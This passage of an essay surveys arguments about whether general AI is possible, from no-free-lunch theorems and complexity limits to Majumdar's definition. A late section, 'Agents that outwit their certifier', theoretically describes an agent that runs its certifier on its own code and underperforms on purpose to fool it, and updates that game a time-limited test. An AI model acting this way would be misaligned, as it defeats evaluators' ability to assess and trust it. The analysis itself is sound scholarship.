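A textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David proves, without using an average, that for every learner there is a task on which it probably does badly although another learner does perfectly. This is closer to Legg's result, which does rule out a program that learns everything computable. How much such failures matter depends on whether anyone will ever face those tasks.

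### The reply that real tasks have patterns

Counting every function equally amounts to assuming that a coin toss decided each answer. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that, under this assumption, the next symbol after a million 1s in a row is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. They argue that real data have patterns, that neural networks favour patterns of the same kind, and that the theorems therefore have little bearing on real machine learning.

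They also prove a version of the theorem that uses Kolmogorov complexity. Random labels are almost never compressible, so a classifier of limited length can do little better than guessing on a large enough set of them. This limit does not apply to labels that follow a short rule.

To show that real data aren't like coin tosses, Goldblum and colleagues compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews with a standard program. The compressed file was 393 megabytes, compared with 837 when they randomly shuffled the data first. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes.

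Surprisingly, one learner can exploit the patterns in very different kinds of data. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which are designed for images and assume that neighbouring pixels are related. They turned each column in tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into a pixel, so neighbouring pixels had no special connection. The networks still predicted well.

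Goldblum and colleagues explain this by how far they can compress the trained networks. If a network fits into K bits and has learned from n examples, then with 99% probability its error rate on new examples from the same source exceeds its error rate on the old ones by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln 100) / 2n).

For a 10,000-bit network and a million examples, this is about 6 percentage points. In the experiments, such bounds accounted for most of the networks' performance.

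Their evidence that language models prefer simple sequences is more mixed. GPT-3 gives exponentially lower probability to number sequences that need longer formulas, but this preference may have come from the huge amount of human text it was trained on. So they also tested the smaller GPT-2 before any training. They had each model write 100,000 sequences of 100 bits and measured the shortest block that produces each sequence when repeated. The average length was 98.36 bits for coin tosses, about 98.00 for untrained models, and between 46 and 61 for trained ones. The difference between untrained models and coin tosses is statistically clear but tiny, so nearly all the preference for simplicity on this test came from training. On sequences of only ten bits, the untrained models did show a strong preference.

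Goldblum and colleagues also support a practical form of Yampolskiy's suggestion. If one uses 20,000 test examples to pick the best of 100 million models, there is a more than 99% chance that its accuracy on new examples will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test score. (Their formula gives about 2.4 points.) This holds even if the labels are coin tosses, but then the chosen model would score about 52% on the test and 50% on new examples. Choosing among many models takes relatively few test examples, but it helps only if one of the models suits the problem.

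### What makes a pattern simple

Later papers have developed the reply in different ways. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), neural networks learn representations that are "relatively universal" across real-world problems compared with those of other models. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) examines a different equal-weighting assumption, that all inputs are equally common. It proves that a version of the textbook theorem still holds when some inputs are much more common than others, but with a different condition on the number of training examples.

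*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) attributes the success of neural networks to a selection effect. The problems scientists and engineers work on usually have a structure that training can find. This explains why networks work despite the theorems, but it also gives some support to LeCun's point about blind spots. If people mostly work on problems whose patterns they or their tools can detect, success on those problems reveals little about the rest.

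The claim that the world is simple is also an assumption. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises a version of the reference-machine problem, because one would have to explain why the models that are simple in one particular description should be the good ones.

Experience alone can't fill the gap. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the counting argument to whole problems instead of single answers. Suppose a learner has solved a thousand problems with three inputs, and the answer was always yes. If every possible series of problems counts equally, the next problem is still equally likely to be any of the eight functions. Past success with simple explanations therefore supports using them again only if one already assumes that the future will resemble the past. They make this objection to Goldblum's paper, asking what its "low complexity" is relative to, and why.

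Ebtekar and colleagues' own answer is a version of Solomonoff's ideal predictor that can look up everything the learner already has access to, such as the contents of the web. It favours programs that are short given this information. They prove that a rival's advantage over it is at most the amount of further information about the data in the rival's program, plus a constant. A program containing next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody can write that program this year. The ideal predictor may still do badly, but no method available to the learner would do much better. However, this guarantee is for an uncomputable predictor, and they describe the evidence that current AI systems resemble it as preliminary.

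### Spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also put the no-free-lunch argument in terms of energy. A system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a finite set should do better. This is a separate argument, because the no-free-lunch theorems don't involve energy.

The view that no intelligence is general assumes that tasks have nothing in common. There are infinitely many multiplication problems, and a child who learns the schoolbook method can solve all of them, given enough paper. Because one method covers them all, the energy spent on learning it averages zero per problem.

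The argument also assumes that the system must learn every task in advance. An agent needs no energy for a task until it encounters that task, and it will only ever encounter finitely many. SAI also depends on learning tasks as they arise. Goldfeder and colleagues call the space of possible skills "effectively unbounded", so if their argument ruled out a general learner, it would also rule out a system that can learn any useful skill.

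Even when a system prepares for unrelated tasks in advance, it doesn't have to divide its resources equally. It could spend half its energy on one task, a quarter on the next, and so on. If it had a million joules, the twentieth task would get about one joule. Every task would get some energy, but the later ones would soon get too little to be useful.

A limit on memory is a better argument. By the earlier estimate of how much its wiring can hold, a brain could store at most about 30 million unrelated, patternless tables of yes-or-no answers to 30-bit questions. Real skills have far more in common than such tables do, so the number of skills a finite system can have depends mostly on how much they overlap.

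### Specialist and general models

Goldfeder and colleagues compare an AI that folds only proteins with one that folds both proteins and laundry, and expect the first to be better at proteins. In one sense this must be true, since under any fixed limit on size and speed, the best protein program is at least as good at proteins as the best general program. This is because the general program could itself be used only for proteins.

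But developers have to find a good program by training. Training on other tasks hurts when the tasks compete for the network's capacity or pull its parameters in conflicting directions, an effect known as negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that it helps when tasks share structure. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold, whose results date from 2021.

Goldblum and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of a small image-recognition network, GoogLeNet, and a large one, ViT. They averaged the two networks' outputs, with a penalty that favoured the small network unless the large one fitted the data better. The table gives accuracy on two small data sets (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and a large one (ImageNet).

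| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two data sets and fell three points short on the other. A combination with a different large network matched GoogLeNet on both small data sets and came within half a point of the large network on ImageNet. But the combined system contains both networks and needs the computation of both.

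In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that two specialist systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had scored 28 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. A year later it reported that a version of its general model, Gemini, had scored 35 on the new problems. This is evidence against a lasting advantage for specialists, although the two sets of problems were different and the Gemini version had extra training in mathematics.

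Recent experiments also suggest that broad training can work without any real data. Ebtekar and colleagues describe experiments, extended by Cowsik and colleagues in 2026, in which networks trained only on the output of random programs generalise strongly to new inputs. They argue that the synthetic data can't fully explain this, so the networks themselves must have a useful bias. These experiments show breadth, but not that such a network would beat a specialist.

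LeCun said in February 2026 that language models do well in code, mathematics and law, but that no robot can yet do what a cat can, as Hindustan Times reported. That is evidence of a gap in today's general models, but it doesn't show that a specialized system would fill it.

Goldfeder and colleagues also weaken their prediction with an exception. They say a general system might match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different kinds of questions to different parts of the network. Many large models already do this. If such a system counts as a specialist, the prediction is hard to test, because any general model that matches AlphaFold could contain a protein specialist. The user would still have one system that does both general and protein work.

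### Whether the replacement meets the same requirements

Goldfeder and colleagues define SAI as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at "any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. The definition in their abstract is narrower, since it requires SAI to exceed humans only at the *important* things humans can do.

Read strictly, the definition of SAI can't be met, because people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly and no system can get better results. Changing the requirement to "match or exceed" would solve this problem. The no-free-lunch theorems are a more serious difficulty for the paper's argument. Adapting to a new task is a form of learning, so the theorems imply that no system adapts better than any other when averaged over all possible tasks. SAI avoids this by covering only tasks that people can do or would find useful, and a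 definition of AGI based on human abilities avoids it in the same way.

SAI meets the consistency requirement mainly because its name omits the word "general". Its range is wider than that of Hassabis's definition, which covers only cognitive tasks that humans can do. LeCun and his coauthors also object to using human performance as the benchmark, but showing that a system exceeds humans requires measuring humans. LeCun still describes his goal in human terms. In June 2026 he said that the systems his company is building might go "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

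Whether SAI can be assessed depends on its measure, the speed of learning. Speed is easy to measure on one task, but the paper rejects OpenAI's definition because its set of tasks keeps growing, and the set of tasks that SAI must learn grows too. Testers would have to choose a sample of tasks, and their choice can reverse the ranking of two systems, as the choice of weights can in Legg and Hutter's measure. For example, one system might learn one type of task in 1 hour and another type in 100 hours, while a second system needs 10 hours for either. The first system is faster on average only if more than 10 in 11 of the sampled tasks are of the first type.

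A definition of usefulness could settle how much each type of task should count. Goldfeder and colleagues don't give one, and say the choice of definition is "largely orthogonal" to their arguments. But without one, a tester can't tell which of these two systems is closer to SAI.

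## The view that these limits make AGI impossible

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general" but still expect machines to exceed people at the tasks people do. Other writers argue that machines can't even match people. The theorems about program length don't support that claim, because they apply to every finite system, and people may be finite systems too. Anyone arguing against human-level AGI therefore has to identify some difference between people and machines.

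Max Schlereth bases his case that AGI is impossible on computability, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith base theirs on the mathematics of complex systems, and the biologist Johannes Jaeger bases his on the way organisms set their own goals. The three cases have had different amounts of scrutiny. Schlereth's list of his papers, updated in May 2026, includes only papers deposited on PhilPapers and Zenodo, which don't peer-review them. Routledge, an academic publisher, published Landgrebe and Smith's book. Jaeger's paper first circulated as a preprint and builds on a 2022 article that he, Andrea Roli and Stuart Kauffman published in the peer-reviewed journal *Frontiers in Ecology and Evolution*.

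### The Infinite Choice Barrier

Schlereth (2025) calls his main result the Infinite Choice Barrier. It concerns "irreducibly infinite" sets of decision problems, which no program can list in full. He claims that for any algorithm and any margin of error, such a set contains a problem on which the algorithm misses the best answer by at least that margin. He concludes that no algorithm can be a domain-general problem solver.

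Schlereth's proof relies on Rice's theorem. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem* explains that, roughly, no program can examine every other program and decide whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. The theorem applies to being close to optimal on every problem, so no program can test all programs for this property. Schlereth infers that no program has it, but this doesn't follow. For example, it is easy to write a program that doubles its input, even though no program can decide whether any given program does this.

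The result is also false as he states it. Suppose the problems are all the programs that never stop, and the question about each is whether it stops. No program can list exactly these problems, but a program that always answers "no" gets every one right.

Schlereth could repair the claim by choosing a harder set. If the set contains all programs, including those that stop, the halting problem means that every algorithm fails on some of them. But many members of an undecidable set are easy. For example, a simple checker can correctly report that a program without loops always stops. People also have no method that settles all the remaining cases, so these failures don't distinguish people from machines.

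Schlereth also argues that an algorithm can never reach a concept outside its "frame", the fixed set of symbols and rules it works with. For example, he says a machine trained only in Newtonian physics could not arrive at Einstein's idea that time is relative. But a finite alphabet allows infinitely many texts, and Einstein explained relative time with the letters and mathematical signs that Newtonian physicists already used. Fixed rules aren't an obstacle either, since a universal machine with a few fixed rules can run programs that follow any other rules. If "symbols" means concepts instead of letters, then Schlereth is assuming that algorithms can't form new concepts, which is what he set out to prove.

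He also argues that learning fails when extreme outcomes are so common that the average is infinite, as he thinks happens in business and social life. He says entropy is then infinite too, but it need not be. If an outcome is at least n with probability 1/n for every positive whole number n, the average is infinite, but the entropy is only about 2.95 bits. A prediction that the outcome will be below 100 is right 99% of the time, and an agent could learn to make this prediction by counting past outcomes.

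Schlereth has published a version of his proof for Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Coq can confirm that a conclusion follows from a proof's assumptions, but not that those assumptions describe AI systems.

In one of his examples, according to mita, in *AGI is Impossible [Paper Summary]*, a wife asks whether she has gained weight. An AI considers an honest answer, a tactful one and an affectionate one, but each raises new considerations, so its calculations never settle, whereas a person simply decides. In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, a reader objected that ChatGPT just gives an answer. Any program can do the same if it has a time limit and returns the best answer it has found by then.

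Schlereth's recommendation is milder than his titles suggest. According to mita, he proposes limiting the definition of AGI to economic activity or other specific domains, with human-level performance as the goal.

### Whether incompressible problems are unlearnable

Schlereth uses Kolmogorov complexity in a companion paper. In *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, posted under the name ICBTheory, he says that many problems involving social meaning are "formally incompressible and thus unlearnable by any finite algorithm". An incompressible problem has no description shorter than itself, so a learner has no pattern from which to generalise.

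It is hard to see how he could establish that these problems are incompressible, since Chaitin's theorem means that nobody can prove this of a long record of social life. The limited evidence suggests that they can be compressed. For example, Goldblum and colleagues greatly compressed Amazon reviews, which record people's opinions.

It also doesn't follow that incompressible information is unlearnable. A directory that gives each of a thousand people a random six-digit number contains about 20,000 bits, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print it. An agent can't derive the numbers, but it can read the directory and store it in 2.5 kilobytes. People learn one another's names in the same way. A reader of Schlereth's post made this point about AGI, saying that a machine could memorise the human solution to an incompressible problem.

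A sequence of events can be highly complex and still be predicted well, even if nobody can observe the events in advance. The online notes *Algorithmic Information Theory* explain that for almost every sequence from an ergodic random process (one whose long-run averages are the same in nearly every run), complexity per symbol approaches the process's entropy rate. The record of a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time therefore has a complexity of about 469,000 bits, so no short program can print it. Yet always guessing heads is right about 90% of the time. If social life contains some randomness of this kind, that randomness limits people's predictions too.

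### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons (University at Buffalo, *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*). According to Rapaport's summary in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they argue that human-level intelligence requires a software emulation of the human brain, which in turn requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain does. But the brain is a complex system, and they claim that mathematics can't model complex systems well enough to predict them.

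*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which restates the case, lists features that make a system complex and not just complicated, such as dependence on context, evolution over time and the lack of a stable set of possible states. It says that faster computers wouldn't help, because what's missing is an adequate model.

The argument's main formal claim is that complex systems aren't ergodic, so data from one period or one person may not represent another. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample of language could be adequate for training a machine. Non-ergodicity is a real difficulty for learners, but some non-ergodic processes are easy to predict. Suppose someone tosses a coin once and records the result forever, producing a sequence of all 0s or all 1s. The average over many such sequences is one half, which can't be learned from one sequence, but a learner that copies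 the previous bit makes at most one mistake. The limit on the errors of Solomonoff's ideal predictor also holds without ergodicity.

Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (*Cosmos + Taxis*, 2024) that the book shows only that nobody currently knows how to model such systems. To show that nobody ever could, Landgrebe and Smith would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, and they don't give one. They say instead that the necessary mathematics would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He adds that a textbook on complex systems that they cite describes those systems as algorithmic.

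He also doubts that AGI needs an accurate model of a brain. Landgrebe and Smith say that even an approximate model must fail because its errors grow exponentially, which would prevent it from predicting what a particular person will do. If the errors in a weather model double every day, an error of one part in a thousand grows about a thousandfold in ten days and makes the forecast useless, but the model can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, a program could converse as well as a person without predicting what any particular person would say. Rapaport notes that no generic human brain exists to copy, and that AGI only has to perform within the human range.

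Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, accept that machines can produce partial emulations, which they compare to weather forecasts. In their book, they say that such inexact predictions aren't good enough for complex tasks in natural surroundings. But people also act on incomplete knowledge. In Rapaport's example, a self-driving car can have fewer serious accidents than human drivers without a mathematical proof that it is safe.

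### Whether humans are exempt

If a theorem limits every algorithm, it also limits people, unless their brains do something that no algorithm can. Schlereth therefore needs evidence that human brains are exempt, as do Landgrebe and Smith if they want to show that no program could match human behaviour.

When a reader asked Schlereth how people differ from AI, he replied that "artificial" meant algorithmic and bound to symbols. He granted that people share some of these traits, "but obviously, there seems to be more than that". His evidence was the reader's own message, which he found too nuanced and ironic to come from a purely algorithmic mind. Another reader asked how that followed. Human creativity doesn't rule out a program that could do the same things.

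Landgrebe and Smith say that mathematics can't model will or consciousness, so machines will never have either. But the brain could be carrying out a computation that is too complicated for anyone to write down.

The best-known argument that humans are exempt from these limits comes from philosopher John Lucas and physicist Roger Penrose. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) summarises it. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system with basic arithmetic has a true sentence it can't prove. Lucas and Penrose say that human mathematicians can see that the sentence is true. If mathematicians can do this for every such system, no algorithm captures everything they can see.

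But mathematicians can infer the sentence's truth only if they know that the system is consistent. If their own reasoning follows an algorithm too complicated to survey, they may be unable to tell whether it is consistent. Penrose holds that the procedures available to mathematicians ought to be knowable. *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009) quotes a different objection from Turing, who wrote that the argument requires a machine that never makes errors, "but this is not a requirement for intelligence". Mathematicians make errors too, so Gödel's theorem may not apply to everything they believe.

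*Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) tries to avoid these objections by working directly with Turing machines. It concludes that at least one human, in a certain physical set-up, can't be both computable and sound in a specific sense. Someone who thinks brains are computable can accept this and deny that the human is sound in that sense.

*Beyond Turing Machines* argues that a system that interacts with its surroundings can do more than any machine fully specified in advance. This may be true of people, but a computer that receives outside data can also gain information its original program lacked.

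A reader of Schlereth's post argued from physics that a computer could in principle simulate the brain's particles, however slowly. Anyone who thinks brains are exempt from the limits on computers would need to identify a physical process in the brain that no computer can simulate well enough to reproduce what people do. Penrose has proposed one, the collapse of quantum states in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. The proposal is speculative, and nobody has shown that brains use such a process to do anything uncomputable.

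### Jaeger's argument from agency

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) starts from biology. He lists seven marks of general intelligence: reasoning, problem solving, learning, common sense, setting one's own goals, dealing with ambiguity, and creating new ways to represent knowledge. He thinks algorithms can handle only reasoning, problem solving, and some forms of learning.

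Jaeger's central claim is that a program has no goals of its own, so it is a tool for somebody else's goals and never an agent. A living cell makes its own enzymes and membranes, and these maintain the conditions in which the cell can make more of them. This self-manufacture, which biologists call *autopoiesis*, gives the cell a goal that nobody assigned to it, staying alive. A program doesn't have to do anything to go on existing, since people can store, erase and reload it, and its objective always comes from outside.

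This argument doesn't depend on program length. Jaeger counts a bacterium as an agent, but not a language model of any size. He accepts that software can imitate self-manufacture, and mentions self-reproducing patterns in grid simulations and programs that rewrite their own rules. But he thinks such a simulation would be incomplete and would still run on hardware it hadn't made. He doesn't rule out artificial agents, but if anyone ever creates AGI, he expects it to come out of a biological laboratory.

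Whether this excludes AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI must set its own goals in Jaeger's sense, today's software doesn't qualify. An AGI that only has to do the work people do could pursue goals that people gave it.

Jaeger tries to connect agency to performance through what he calls the problem of relevance. Organisms live in a "large world", where they have to work out what matters before they have a well-defined problem to solve. Deciding what matters is itself a problem that needs defining, which leads to an infinite regress. He says algorithms can't escape this regress but even a bacterium can, because evolution has given it a way to tell nutrients from toxins. Designers could give a machine a similar starting preference, or training could produce one. Jaeger would answer that the preference isn't the machine's own. That is a point about agency, and it leaves open how well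 the machine performs. If he means that no algorithm could *behave* as organisms do, his argument also requires organisms to be exempt from the limits on computation.

### Predictions and results from 2026

Landgrebe and Smith argue in their book that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in every conversation. If LeCun was right in February 2026 that language models do well in code, mathematics and law, developers can collect enough data to train models that use language well in at least some demanding fields. His remark isn't a controlled test, and it doesn't show that the models respond well in every conversation, which people don't do either.

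LeCun's view also bears on Jaeger's prediction that algorithms can't compete with people when problems are ambiguous or poorly defined. Legal work often involves such problems, so success there would count against the prediction. LeCun also observes that no robot can yet do what a cat can. This fits Jaeger's prediction better, but it describes only current robots and doesn't show that a better one is impossible.

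In 2026 experiments by Cowsik and colleagues, networks trained only on the output of random programs generalised to new inputs. This makes it harder to claim that algorithms can only repeat their training data. Schlereth could reply that the new inputs still belonged to the networks' original frame, but if he counts every success as proof that the answer was already inside the frame, no result could refute him. Performance tests cannot refute Jaeger's claim about agency either, because he would regard a program that appeared to choose its own goals as a good imitation.

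## The view that generality needs a stated set of tasks and resources

People who disagree about AGI often have different tasks in mind, or different limits on time and memory. Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "this agent is an AGI" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks and the limits.

He thinks the usual one-line definitions fail for this reason. "Human-level" sets no fixed standard, because people differ in their abilities, education and tools. "Able to solve any problem" is impossible to satisfy if the problems include the halting problem. If someone leaves out the impossible problems, the choice of what to leave out becomes the real definition. "Able to learn anything" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorems.

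### Majumdar's definition

Majumdar defines AGI as a relation between an agent A and four other things. These are a set of tasks, a distribution μ that gives each task a weight, a score Π from 0 to 1 for how well the agent does, and a budget B that limits computation, memory, data, time and the use of outside tools. For a list of separate tasks τ, the agent's generality is its average score:

G(A) = Σ μ(τ) × Π(τ, A; B)

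Suppose three tasks have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on them. Its generality is the weighted average, 0.67. Majumdar also uses a stricter measure, the highest score that the agent reaches on a stated share of the tasks by weight. If the share is 80%, this agent gets 0.6, because it scores at least 0.6 on the first two tasks, which make up 80% of the weight.

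To count as an AGI, the agent must also satisfy nine axioms. The breadth axiom requires a minimum score on most tasks, for example 90% of them by weight. Four more require the agent to adapt to a task after limited practice, do better on new tasks because of earlier ones, combine tasks it can already do, and cope with small changes to tasks. The last four require it to pursue goals stated in general terms, benefit from tools, judge its own chances of success accurately, and respect constraints.

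Some of these axioms penalise very good agents. One requires tools to raise the agent's average score by a fixed amount, say 0.05, but an agent that already averages 0.97 without tools can gain at most 0.03. A perfect agent would therefore fail this axiom. If it was perfect from the start, it would also fail the axiom about learning from earlier tasks.

The definition also doesn't require the tasks to be varied. When Majumdar proves that AGI status depends on the distribution, he puts all the weight on one task, and the agent counts as an AGI because it does that task well. A chess program could qualify in the same way. Within this framework, "more general" can mean a higher average on the same tasks with the same budget, but that average doesn't measure breadth unless the person who chose the tasks chose a broad set.

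### What his theorems prove

Majumdar's best-known claim is that AGI is fragile, because "arbitrarily small" changes in the task distribution can make an agent stop qualifying as AGI. He proves this by adding weight to a task that the agent fails. He measures the change by total variation distance, the largest difference between the weights that two distributions give to any one group of tasks.

Suppose the breadth axiom allows failure on 10% of tasks and the agent currently fails 2%. The task distribution must then shift by more than 8 percentage points to push the agent's failures above the limit. Majumdar's theorem covers only shifts larger than 10 points, so it doesn't show that an arbitrarily small shift can break the axiom. That can happen only if the agent is already at the limit. A shift of 8 points also lowers the average score by at most 0.08.

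In practice this stability may be of little use. If a test consists of a thousand fixed questions and users later ask different ones, the total variation distance between the two sets of questions is 100%, however similar the questions are. Majumdar is right that a good test score guarantees nothing about other tasks unless we also assume something about how they are related to the tasks on the test.

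He also gives a bound on how far an agent's results on n practice tasks can differ from its true average. The expected gap is at most

√(2I/n),

where I is the mutual information between the finished agent and its practice tasks, which measures how much one could learn about those tasks by examining the agent. Majumdar infers that when I is small, good practice results can't reliably certify good performance on new tasks. This reads the bound backwards. With 10,000 practice tasks, an I of 50 nats (about 72 bits) allows a gap of 0.1, while an I of half a nat allows only 0.01. An agent with a small I may have learned little, but its practice results are an accurate guide to its true average.

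In an appendix, he makes the stronger claim that practice can't help at all with a new task that is statistically independent of the practice tasks. This would contradict his axiom about learning from earlier tasks, which he states for independent draws from the same distribution. It is also false. The tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time are independent, but an agent that has seen a hundred of them will almost certainly have learned to guess heads.

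Majumdar's "No Distribution-Independent AGI" theorem shows that, for a finite set of tasks, an agent's lowest possible average over all ways of weighting the tasks equals its score on its worst task. This is true, but it doesn't rule out distribution-independent AGI. An agent that scores at least 0.8 on every task averages at least 0.8 under every distribution, so nobody needs to specify the weights. Ruling out such an agent requires showing that every agent does badly on some task in the set. Legg's construction shows this for the set of all computable sequences, but it isn't true for many finite sets.

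His axiom allows an agent to fail some tasks, but he overlooks this in his result on robustness. He claims that an agent isn't robust to a change if the change hurts its score on any positive share of tasks. But if the axiom allows failure on 5% of tasks and the change hurts 3%, the agent still satisfies the axiom.

Majumdar's last theorem in this group is that no finite series of tests can settle, for every possible distribution, whether an agent passes. His proof compares a distribution on which the agent passes with one that gives more than the permitted weight to a task it fails. But if the agent never fails under the first distribution and fails 11% of the time under the second, a thousand tests will easily distinguish them. A weaker version of the theorem is true, because no fixed number of tests can reliably distinguish a failure rate just below the limit from one just above it. Ten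 thousand random tests still measure the failure rate to within 2 percentage points more than 99.9% of the time, which is enough for agents that clearly pass or fail.

### Whether a program could certify AGI

Majumdar also argues that no program can examine an agent's code and always decide correctly whether the agent is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) had applied to traits such as being an "intelligent moral machine".

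*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (Brossard, 2026) proves the theorem in a way that shows where time limits matter. The proof uses two programs that each search for a whole-number solution to an equation such as x² − y² − z² = 1. If they find one, the first program starts behaving like an AGI and the second like a system that isn't an AGI. If there is no solution, both search forever and behave identically. A perfect certifier would give the two programs different verdicts exactly when the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every equation, whether it has a solution, so there is no perfect certifier.

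But Majumdar's agents have a budget. If each agent gets a million steps, the two programs behave differently only if they find a solution within a million steps, and anyone can check that by running them for that long. Majumdar's appendix treats an agent that exceeds its budget as if it ran forever, but a certifier can detect this by counting its steps. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* stresses that Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about what a machine does while running. For example, it is decidable whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776.

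A fixed budget guarantees that a correct certifier exists. In a million steps, an agent can read only a limited number of bits and give a limited number of responses, so it can behave in only finitely many ways. Some finite table gives the right verdict for each. A program containing this table could run an agent on every possible input to find its behaviour, then look up the verdict. This holds even if the set of tasks is infinite, though nobody may know which table is right, as with the number h in Legg's predictor. If the set of tasks is finite and the scores are computable, the certifier doesn't need a table, because it can test the agent on every task.

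The situation is different if the budget grows with the size of the task. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) studies classes of programs that always stop, such as those that run in polynomial time (within a limit that grows like a fixed power of the input's length). A certifier can decide any property of these programs that depends on finitely many of their answers. But whether an agent succeeds on all of infinitely many tasks may depend on all its answers, so testing might never settle it.

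Majumdar's breadth axiom is easier to check because it allows some failures. An evaluator who can calculate the weights and scores can test the agent on the most common tasks until they make up 99.9% of the total weight. This gives the failure rate on all tasks to within 0.1 percentage points, so the result is uncertain only for agents very close to the allowed limit.

Even with stated tasks and resources, checking generality may take too much computation to be practical. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes this point about safety in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Checking a safety property in one fixed, finite environment is always possible in principle, but in the worst case it can be as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Checking that the property holds in *all* finite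 environments is undecidable. A certificate of generality has the same weakness if people apply it beyond the tasks and resource limits it covers.

### Agents that outwit their certifier

Part of Majumdar's conclusion holds again when the certifier has limited time. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study a program that decides whether to accept proposed updates to an agent. For any such program, they construct an update that runs the program on the update's own code and uses the verdict to choose its behavior, so that an accepted update makes the agent perform badly and a rejected one would have made it perform well. The problem remains even if the program can use randomness and make occasional errors.

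Their construction assumes unlimited time, but a similar one works with a time limit. Suppose agents have ten seconds for each task and the certifier takes one second. An agent can spend its first second running the certifier on its own code, then fail on purpose if the certifier classifies it as an AGI and do well otherwise. If the certifier takes a minute instead, the agent runs out of time before it gets the result, and the certifier has time to run the agent and check how it performs.

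Majumdar restricts the certifier to the same budget as the agents or to another stated budget. His framework therefore probably still implies some limit on self-certification, but the limit is on what an agent can check in the time it has.

He concludes that plans for recursive self-improvement are "ill-posed" if they rely on an agent certifying itself or its successors. This goes too far, because such a plan doesn't need a certifier that is right about every possible agent. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that one particular program has the property. An agent could adopt only changes that it can prove are improvements. It would miss some good updates, but Moser and colleagues show only that no procedure can avoid both kinds of error.

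They also show that both kinds of error disappear if the list of proposed updates is finite and the score depends only on a limited run of the agent, since one can then test every proposal. But the guarantee covers only this limited score, and they construct a chain of updates that each raise the limited score and lower the true one. For example, if the tests cover only an agent's first hour of work, each version could do slightly better in that hour and slightly worse afterwards.

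### Wang on working with too little

Majumdar adds a resource limit to a definition that would also make sense without one. Pei Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* instead makes working with insufficient knowledge and resources part of what intelligence means. An intelligent system in this sense has finite hardware, can't control what happens around it, and may receive new goals at any time with any deadline.

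Wang argues that most AI systems have limited resources but not insufficient ones, because they only attempt tasks for which they have enough. If an algorithm takes three seconds to solve a problem, a user who stops it after two gets no answer, and waiting longer than three doesn't improve the answer. When a disk is full, the user decides what to delete. Wang wants the system to handle such shortages itself. Researchers have built parts of such a system, including "anytime" algorithms, which keep improving an answer until someone interrupts them, but he says that few systems allow for every kind of shortage at once.

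Legg and Hutter object that resource limits are either superfluous or wrong in a definition of intelligence. They say that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And if a rat could do the same things as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller.

Wang replies that systems with limited and unlimited resources differ in kind, and that giving a limited system more and more resources need not make it resemble an unlimited one. Leike and Hutter's tables come close to AIXI's score, but they are too large to build, so they are little help in designing a system with limited resources.

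Wang accepts the consequence that solving a problem no longer takes intelligence once people have a complete method for it and enough computing power to run it. He thinks this explains why people stop calling something AI once it works. On this view, a faster computer can still need intelligence, because it can face harder problems for which its resources are again insufficient.

By this standard, an agent is presumably more general if it can respond sensibly to more kinds of task, at less convenient times and with tighter deadlines. A finite agent can be intelligent in Wang's sense, and only an agent with limits can be. It is unclear whether such an agent can be optimal, because Wang describes the right behaviour as doing what is reasonable given the system's knowledge and resources, and he gives no score for identifying the best system.

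### The best program for a given machine

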